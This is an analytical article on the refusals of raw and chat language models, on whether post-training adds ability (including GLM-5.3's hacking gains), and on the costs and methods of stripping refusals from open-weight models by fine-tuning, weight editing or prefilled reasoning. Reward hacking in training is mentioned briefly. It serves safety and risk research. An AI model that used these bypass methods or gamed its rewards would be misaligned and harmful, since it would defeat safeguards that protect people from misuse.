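
These refusals are too easy to shift in either direction for a developer to rely on them. When the researchers supplied an apologetic opening, Olmo refused 99.4% of the unsafe requests but also 89.1% of the safe ones. After an agreeable opening, it refused only 17.7% of the unsafe requests, and the share of harmful responses rose to 56.5%. With another opening word, changing the spacing and punctuation before it cut harmful responses from 42.4% to 0.2%. On two raw Qwen3 models, however, the formatting that was safer for Olmo led to fewer refusals.

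The source of such refusals is disputed. They may come from chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text. But when a test found refusals in three small raw models, one of them from the Qwen family, sceptics suspected that developers had deliberately added instruction data, which would mean the models weren't properly raw.

The sceptics have good evidence about Qwen. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that the developers put "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to improve instruction following, as they had for previous Qwen models. They also used Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. This doesn't prove that the instruction data contained refusals, but it makes Qwen a poor example of what a model learns from the web alone.

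Chatbot transcripts also reach pretraining text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo 3's training sources for their analysis of the model, each with a paragraph that opens with a stock refusal phrase such as "As an AI". But neither chatbot transcripts nor Qwen's instruction data can explain LLaMA 1's refusals, because its training text was older than ChatGPT.

Raw models' refusals may come partly from ordinary human writing, which is full of people declining to help. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity linked to the assistant character in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in the raw versions, the models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. A raw model that has learned to imitate such people could plausibly refuse a harmful request because they would.

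Researchers can test the effects of training data by changing it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of Olmo's late pretraining text and trained the model again. Opening a reply with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on the mathematics problems, up from 2.4% without the edit. They made no such edit for refusals, where their only evidence is that the model's internal activity resembles its activity on certain documents.

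Other researchers have deliberately put safety training into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Attacks on the raw model succeeded 9.89% of the time without this method and 1.01% of the time with its best version. Developers can therefore design pretraining so that a raw model resists harmful requests. When a raw model resists them without being designed to, as LLaMA 1 did, the cause remains uncertain.

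### Are recent raw models still raw?

Olmo 3 shows how much instruction data a recent raw model may have seen. After the main stage of pretraining, it was trained on another 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that 6.1% of these were instruction data and about 6.5% were worked reasoning written by other models. Those shares are small, but 6.1 billion tokens is a lot of training in answering requests.

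*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that Qwen's developers used a large chat model from the previous generation to write pretraining data, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the ability of raw Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions to this kind of data, and warns that these models may not represent raw models in general.

Worked examples now make some of these models perform worse. The Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 38.2% when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 23.8% when they put four worked examples first. GPT-3's users needed examples to get an answer in the right form, whereas Qwen2.5's developers had already taught the model that form during pretraining.

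A recent raw model needs less prompting to give a usable answer to a harmful request, so raw models are probably easier to use now than the five models from 2023 suggest. But a recent model may also refuse more often. Any protection it has would then depend less on difficulty of use and more on refusals, which a couple of words can switch off in Olmo's case.

Researchers who want a properly raw model now have to look for one. Arcee AI published one for research, which *Trinity Large* describes as an early version saved after 10 trillion of the planned 17 trillion training tokens, none of them instruction data. Even that version was probably trained on plenty of text written by other models. The full dataset included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the later stages of training covered only 7 trillion tokens, so unless the company left some of the synthetic text out, the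 early version must have been trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

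## Does instruction tuning add ability or make existing ability easier to reach?

The chat versions of newer models do much better than raw models with borrowed prompts, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may mostly bring out what a model learned in pretraining. If so, a raw model is nearly as dangerous as its chat version and only looks harmless because it is awkward to use. But post-training may also teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, in which case the raw model really is less dangerous.

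### Learning from ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

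The reward model gives each answer a number r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step. In its simplest form, the ideal result of this training is

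p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × e^(r/β) / Z

where x is the prompt, y an answer, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

In this formula, training multiplies the old model's probabilities. Suppose a good answer scores high enough to multiply its odds by 100. If the old model gave that answer 1% of the time, the new one gives it about half the time. If the old model gave it one time in a billion, the new one gives it one time in ten million, which is still too rare to be useful. Real training runs only approximate the formula, and a long run with a weak penalty can produce a model very different from the original. Still, the formula explains why many researchers expect this kind of training to favour things that a model already writes occasionally.

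InstructGPT's results fit that expectation fairly well. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model surely knew less, but people could get at what it knew. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so the examples closed part of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, despite very little training on either task. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed "more careful prompting".

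Some effects are harder to classify. On tasks that supplied all the information needed, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That could be a new ability or just a better habit of sticking to the text. The tuning also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into the training data.

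If tuning brings out what a model knows, it does so for anyone who asks, which is the reason for OpenAI's warning about misuse.

### How little tuning it takes

OpenAI had a paid team and thousands of customers' prompts. In March 2023, ten days after the LLaMA leak, Taori and colleagues at Stanford showed that a small group could instruction-tune a model with much less. They spent under $500 to have one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models write 52,000 example requests and answers. They then spent under $100 to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight rented graphics cards. In a blind comparison, the team's own students preferred the resulting model, Alpaca, in 90 cases and the OpenAI model in 89.

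Alpaca's near tie is stronger evidence of style than of knowledge. Later in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tested models that imitate ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Raters liked the imitations, but on tests of facts and coding they did little better than the raw models they came from, unless the training examples covered the tested tasks. Tuning had copied ChatGPT's confident style but little of its ability. For someone hoping to misuse a model, $600 therefore bought easier access to the smallest LLaMA's limited knowledge.

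ChatGPT owed much of its success to convenience. Jan Leike told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that it was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, and that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had made the model better at dialogue and gave it a chat interface, and millions of people then discovered what it could do.

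In *LIMA*, also from 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned observations like these into the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, without ratings or reinforcement learning. Human judges found the tuned model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

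The URIAL prompt supports this hypothesis, since it got similar behaviour from raw models with three examples and no training. So does the experiment in which a two-token opening raised the raw Olmo 3 7B to the level of its reinforcement-trained version on mathematics problems. The LIMA result is weaker than it sounds. The 43% includes ties, so judges preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, and the requests were mostly ordinary ones that a model with broad knowledge can answer in a single response. A thousand examples may be enough to make a model a pleasant source of advice, but this result doesn't show whether they would make it good at hacking or chemistry.

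### Counting many attempts

To test whether training adds ability, researchers can let the raw model try the same problem many times. If it succeeds once in 200 tries, the ability was there and training only had to make it dependable. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

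In a hypothetical example, a raw model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts allowed | Raw model on A | Raw model on B | Raw average | Trained model on A | Trained model on B | Trained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | over 99% | 0% | 50% |
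| 100 | over 99% | 87% | 93% | over 99% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the raw model when each gets one attempt, but the raw model does far better when each gets 100, because training made the outputs more alike and eliminated the rare approach that solved B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. They compared raw models with reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt or a few. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the raw models caught up and usually overtook them. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time mostly helped models find good solutions in fewer attempts. Training on worked solutions from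 a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Lucky guesses are one reason for caution. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read some of the raw models' solutions and found valid reasoning on hard problems, and guessing can't explain the results on code, where a program has to pass tests. A second reason for caution is that many of their raw models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which had probably already had some of the training that the comparison was meant to test.

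The idea that an ability is already "there" in a raw model is also conceptually unclear. A language model sampled in the ordinary way gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so any raw model would eventually write any program if given unlimited attempts. Nobody would say it therefore has the ability to write all of them. Asking whether training "adds" an ability can only mean asking whether it makes a task achievable with the time and money somebody might actually spend on it.

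How hard a raw model is to use depends on how easily the user can recognise a success. Someone who wants to break into a computer can run each attempt and see whether it works, so a success rate of 1 in 200 may be good enough. Someone who asks for advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure gets 200 answers that all look plausible, and testing even one could take weeks. A raw model's rare successes are therefore much more useful for code than for advice. Post-training that makes the first answer right matters most to people who couldn't have identified the right answer themselves.

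### When reinforcement learning goes further

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes more from short training runs than from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles the trained model often succeeded, while the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On mathematics that the starting model already did well, extended training did little to improve pass rates at high k and sometimes lowered them.

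In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues looked for the mechanism by teaching a model small text-editing functions with meaningless names, so that it could not have seen them in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on problems that nest one function inside another then taught the model to combine the functions it had already learned, even in deeper nestings than any in its training. Neither practice on single functions nor ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions to the nested problems had this effect.

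These are small models and artificial tasks. But if a model can learn to combine known steps during post-training, the biggest improvements should come in work that takes many steps, such as computer hacking.

### Two models from one raw model

Two Chinese models from the summer of 2026 come close to a controlled experiment. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", Z.ai wrote in its launch post, which noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, likewise attributes every gain to post-training on the same base model. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the work as further tuning of the finished GLM-5.2, which would mean that Z.ai did not start again from the raw model. Either way, pretraining can't explain the difference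 between the two models.

The differences are large, particularly in hacking. CyberGym tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers each of 1,507 known bugs in real software. ExploitBench covers 41 bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each step towards taking control. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which a model must exploit bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Z.ai ran all three. Anthropic later ran its own test, in which a model must take full control of an open-source program. The scores appear in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of Anthropic's analysis.

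| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Z.ai | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | Z.ai | 29 of 869 (3.3%) | 105 of 869 (12.1%) |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | Z.ai | 39 of 869 (4.5%) | 130 of 869 (15.0%) |
| Binary exploitation, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 0% | 4% |

Z.ai had an interest in a good result, and its model card describes the test set-up for GLM-5.3 on the three hacking tests but not for GLM-5.2. Set-up can affect scores a lot. According to noze, one agent's success rate on CyberGym ranged from 3.45% to 17.12% depending only on how much information it received about each bug. However, when Japan's AI Safety Institute independently tested GLM-5.3 in October, it found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超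 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic's result is the most striking and the least certain. Vonk reports that Anthropic believed a threshold had been crossed when the score rose from zero for GLM-5.2 to 4% for GLM-5.3. If each model had one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, that increase rests on four successes. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. The result is worth taking seriously mainly because the other tests agree with it. It also fits the US government's assessment of the older model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored zero on Anthropic's test.

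Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview did five months earlier. On Anthropic's stricter scoring of ExploitBench, which counts only complete exploits, Vonk gives 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its capabilities.

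### Was the ability already there?

None of this proves that GLM-5.2, or the raw model beneath it, lacked the ability. Z.ai's results on CyberGym and ExploitGym come from single runs, so they measure pass@1, on which reinforcement-trained models have always looked good. A score of zero on 100 tasks doesn't rule out rare successes either. If GLM-5.3 had a 4% chance per attempt on some task and GLM-5.2 had a 0.1% chance, someone who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need about 74 attempts with the newer model and about 3,000 with the older one. Vonk mentions an eight-hour session with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. At that rate per attempt, the bill would be about $1,500 with the newer model and $61,000 with the older one, a difference that would matter to a teenager but hardly to a government.

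Z.ai's results under two time limits provide a little evidence that extra effort doesn't close the gap. GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks with six hours per task, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 with two hours. If GLM-5.2 had been able to solve more tasks but was slow, tripling its time should have helped more. However, more time for one attempt is not the same as many fresh attempts, so this doesn't replace a pass@k comparison.

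The pattern of gains suggests a way to partly reconcile the two answers. Z.ai reports that the improvement was largest in the later stages of going from finding a bug to exploiting it. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the whole chain 2.8% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes the chain 10.7% of the time, almost four times as often. That is about the same increase as on ExploitGym with the two-hour limit. Real exploits aren't made of equal, independent steps, and a model can go back and repair mistakes. But a model could still start doing something it had almost never done before without learning any single step from scratch.

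On this view, both sides of the dispute are partly right. Pretraining probably supplied most of GLM-5.3's knowledge of memory errors and browsers, and post-training made it able to apply that knowledge for hours without losing track of the task. For someone assessing danger, post-training's contribution counts as added ability, because a raw model that can explain each stage of an attack but can't complete one isn't a competent hacker.

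General improvement alone doesn't explain the gains, because models of similar general ability differ widely in hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index of broad tests by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, up 7 points from GLM-5.2 and level with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But in Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. When US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 bugs. The two models were built on different raw models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the content of the post-training matters.

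Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Yet Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. DeepLearning.AI's article reconciles the two accounts by explaining that Z.ai meant to teach the model to find bugs, but its ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai had intended. A developer may therefore not know in advance how dangerous a round of post-training will make a model.

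### The price of obedience and the price of expertise

Alpaca and GLM-5.3 both came from post-training, but they have little else in common. To make Alpaca, Stanford's team needed an afternoon on rented machines and example answers written by an outside company's model. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai needed tasks that a model could attempt and a reliable way to tell whether it had succeeded. The company said it aimed to build tasks like "real units of expert work", according to Constellation Research. In one task, the model worked in a machine learning engineer's environment, where it had to find out why a training process had slowed down, fix it, and prove that the fix did no damage.

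Z.ai wanted more environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai built the graders without showing them the reference solutions, and trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also had to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a loophole instead of doing the work. An outsider can't skip these checks, because reinforcement learning on a faulty test mostly teaches a model to exploit the fault.

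Then there is the computing. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for each token. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, but some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. At 115 tokens per second, the speed that Z.ai assumed for ExploitGym, a two-hour attempt can produce up to 828,000 tokens. At Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, that is about $3.60. An invented run of 100,000 such attempts would cost some $360,000, or 600 times the price of Alpaca, before anyone paid for the training itself, the failed experiments or the staff. (A laboratory pays less than its customers do, but it also makes more attempts than it keeps.)

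Likewise, in Olmo 3's final runs, the reasoning version took more than 13 times as many extra GPU-hours as the chat version. Z.ai could also start from years of accumulated work. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier model in the series, lists more than 180 authors and describes pretraining on 27 trillion tokens, followed by further training on long tasks for agents.

Making a raw model follow instructions may cost much less than making it expert. Almost any competent programmer could have done what Alpaca's makers did, but most people who might misuse a model could not have done what Z.ai did, including nearly all of those who could have made an Alpaca. Removing a model's refusals is also cheap, because it leaves the model's expertise unchanged. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars.

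The expensive barrier may not stay so high. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's worked solutions is a shortcut, though it requires getting enough of those solutions. AI agents can also do some of the work. Z.ai's card reports that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, a test in which an agent has to post-train a raw model itself. Agents are therefore already of some use, though the test involves much smaller models and shorter training than a project like Z.ai's.

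More importantly, the laboratory has to pay for expertise only once. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a bet that intensive post-training could improve coding and cybersecurity without a larger underlying model. This approach kept Z.ai fairly close to the leading American companies. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of hacking tests, while CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the best US models. Z.ai then published the weights, and the model card shows 410,074 downloads in a month. People who downloaded the model needed only the hardware to run it, not Z.ai's staff, data or training budget.

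CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Within six weeks, Z.ai announced a version that was built on the same raw model and was far better at hacking, so even a thorough test of one version may reveal little about what the next can do.

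## What does it cost to remove a released model's refusals?

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the hacking ability that Z.ai spent heavily on, along with the refusals that Z.ai trained into it. If a user openly asks the model to attack a critical system, it declines. Someone who wants the ability without the refusals only has to undo the refusal training, and since 2023 several research groups have published what this required.

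### Why a little training undoes a lot

Safety training changes which answers a model tends to give, but it doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose safety training cuts the odds that a model answers a certain harmful question from 1:1 to 1:1,000. The model still holds the facts, because otherwise it could never give the answer. To restore the old behaviour, further training has to multiply the odds by 1,000, which is much less work than teaching the model facts it has never seen.

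In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the company's chat models, on only ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. This cost less than $0.20. Afterwards the model would answer almost any harmful request. Developers, by contrast, use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

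Ten examples can't contain much chemistry or programming, so the model must have already known whatever it could now explain. The result also suggests that refusal is largely one general behavior that a model can lose all at once, rather than a separate behavior for each forbidden subject. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports a similar result. Its training examples didn't cover copyright, but the fine-tuned model refused only about 12% of requests on that subject.

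Two techniques lower the cost of removing refusals. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small correction to add to the original weights, which stay unchanged. The correction might contain 131,072 numbers for a block of 67 million weights, so training it takes much less hardware, and the resulting file is small and easy to share. In direct weight editing, also known as abliteration, researchers find a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and alter the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. This method needs no training examples of compliant answers.

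### What researchers paid

Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 2's chat model to stop refusing requests. The money went to generating training examples and renting a single graphics card. The largest model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions before fine-tuning and 5 afterward. Its scores on two general tests rose by one point each, so it had lost no measurable ability. A simple jailbreak was far less effective, and the original models still refused 35% to 55% of the requests in another test set.

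Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost of removing refusals from the newer Llama 3 70B at under $2.50, for 45 minutes on one graphics card. The 8-billion-parameter version cost less than $0.50, or nothing on a free online service. The paper estimates that the computing needed to remove a model's safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The result can be a file smaller than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

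Later studies tested many models under the same conditions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) removed the refusals of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes, both by fine-tuning and by editing the models directly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 attempts at different settings for each pair of attack and model.

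Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 in September 2026 cost the most. Vonk reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, to edit the weights, and estimated that a team experienced in this work would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

| Study | Model | Cost or effort | Effect on refusals | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hosted by OpenAI | 10 examples, under $0.20 | Answers almost any harmful request | – |
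| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 70B | One graphics card, under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | None on two general tests |
| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Safety training removed | – |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | 51 examples for fine-tuning | Compliance rose from typically under 5% to as much as 95% | Knowledge unchanged; ordinary answers typically 10 to 30 points worse after fine-tuning, about the same after direct editing |
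| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | 21 models, up to 8 billion parameters | 40 attempts per attack | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 on every model | Capped at 10% of the original test score |
| Anthropic, from Vonk, 2026 | GLM-5.3, 753 billion parameters | About $4,400, or $1,200 for a practised team | Refusals fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12% | None on science questions |

The last row doesn't show that removal has become harder. Even Anthropic's lower estimate is 800 times as many GPU-hours as *Badllama 3* reports, and size alone doesn't explain the gap, because GLM-5.3 has only about 11 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. Anthropic's total may include testing the edited model, and a model that reasons at length takes longer to test. Anthropic's estimate also implies that almost three quarters of its computing went on learning how to remove the refusals. Failed runs and searches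 for good settings took up an even larger share of the computing for Olmo 3's post-training.

Most users never have to pay to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, because modified versions were online within days of its release. Both the original and the modified versions need data-centre hardware, which each user has to rent or buy.

Someone who has the weights may not need to remove a model's refusals to get around them. Anthropic tested three ways of getting GLM-5.3 to go ahead with an attack in a simulated world, with 50 trials of each. The model went ahead in 64% of trials when told the attack was a security exercise, in 92% when Anthropic wrote the beginning of its reasoning, and in 100% after the edit to remove its refusals. The edit therefore succeeded in only four more trials than writing the beginning of the reasoning, which requires no training. However, after the edit, later users don't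 have to disguise every request.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits from the argument that closed models are safer, and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's comparison of the two companies' safeguards, but it casts little doubt on the finding that the refusals can be removed, since four other groups found the same on other models. Z.ai says it held back the weights for two weeks after announcing GLM-5.3 to finish its safety evaluation and hardening, but the refusals could still be removed for a few thousand dollars.

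### Weakening refusals by accident

People also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary datasets, including the Alpaca examples that had made a raw LLaMA easy to use for a few hundred dollars. The models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget part of its safety training while it learns something else, or its tendency to help may conflict with its tendency to refuse. Their example is a company that turns a chat model into a tutor for high school students and relies on the original developer's safety training without checking whether it still works.

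The accidental effect was also much smaller than the deliberate one when Hossain and colleagues measured both. On their scale from 0 to 1, the chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The accidental effect still matters for misuse, because a business might put its weakened model online, where an attacker could use it without paying to remove its refusals. The model may still refuse some requests, but the attacker can easily try again.

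A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the examples its customers upload. Qi and colleagues tested whether this would be enough by training models on ten examples that had no openly harmful content but were meant to make the model put obedience first. The trained models answered almost any harmful request, so the provider also has to monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model.

### What a compliant answer is worth

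Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge and may reduce it, so results like these do not show that anyone with $200 can have an expert criminal assistant. When Hossain and colleagues chose settings only to make answers look as harmful as possible, some models lost most of their ability. One Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning on which guessing scores a little over 10%. A test that counted only compliance would have made this model look extremely dangerous.

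The paper's main results include only attacks that lower a model's original score by no more than a tenth. This limit makes the results much more credible, but the harmfulness score still depends little on whether an answer is correct. An automatic evaluator rates how compliant, specific and convincing the answer is, and a fluent recipe that doesn't work could score well on all three.

An answer doesn't have to be true to be useful as disinformation. Lermen and colleagues published a sample in which their fine-tuned Llama 2 wrote a newspaper article that denied the risks of smoking and cited a supposed new study that found health benefits. But laboratory instructions are useful only if they work, and the fact that a model writes them instead of refusing is poor evidence that they do.

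Science questions are also a limited check on GLM-5.3's hacking ability. If an edit reduced the model's reliability from 80% to 78% per step, its success rate on a ten-step exploit would fall from 10.7% to 8.3%, a loss of more than a fifth. A test of single questions could easily miss a drop that small. Running the exploit tests on the edited model would be a better check.

### When the starting point is a raw model

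Fine-tuning that removes refusals also teaches a raw model to answer requests. Before any tampering, the raw version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 for harmfulness in Hossain and colleagues' tests, about half its chat version's 0.64. After reading outputs from both, they concluded that the raw model probably scored lower because it followed instructions poorly, which made it harder to use. One round of fine-tuning removed that difference. After the most effective attack on each model, every undefended model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the raw Mistral, scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

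The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker would do better to start from a raw model or a chat model. After tampering, the chat versions of the Llama 3 models were somewhat more harmful than the raw versions, because they refused about as often but gave better answers. Among the Qwen3 models, the chat versions were less harmful, because they refused more and gave worse answers to harmful requests. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the raw version.

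These differences are small and vary between model families. Publishing only the chat version of a model therefore doesn't seem to protect much against fine-tuning. Publishing only the raw version doesn't seem to either, at least by the harmfulness score, though the chat version may have skills from post-training that this score doesn't measure.

### What the safety gap measures

Because a model's compliance and knowledge both matter, Dombrowski and colleagues combine them in what they call "effective dangerous capabilities", a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

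A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one might itself be dangerous. They use an estimate instead:

danger = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model gets right on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to weapons. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. Dombrowski and colleagues used another model to generate these requests, 283 of which are about biological weapons. To keep refusals from distorting the accuracy score, they took whichever of the options A to D the model gave the highest probability, even if a refusal was more probable.

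Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from around 55% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 for danger, whatever their size, because they rarely complied with dangerous requests. Once the safeguards were removed and the models complied, danger scores rose more for the larger models because they knew more.

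The table shows how this works for the smallest and largest models. The accuracies are the approximate values Dombrowski and colleagues report. The compliance rates (4% before removal and 94% after) are invented and are the same for both models.

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Danger with safeguards | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Danger without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.80 |
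| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Safety gap, corrected for guessing | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The last row corrects for guessing, which the toolkit doesn't do. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses every answer gets a quarter of them right on average. If it always complied, it would score 0.25 for danger despite being useless. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 55% then means that it can answer 40% without guessing, and 85% means 80%. On the corrected measure, the gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest, instead of growing by about half. The uncorrected measure therefore overstates how dangerous small models are and understates how much size matters.

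Even the corrected measure relies on a model being as good at harmful requests as at harmless questions on related subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse at them, which would make their estimate too high. Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage that shows up in longer answers. After fine-tuning, the Llama 3 models chose the right options as often as before, but their written answers to harmless trivia questions became noticeably worse. This loss was smaller in the larger models, which are the most useful to an attacker.

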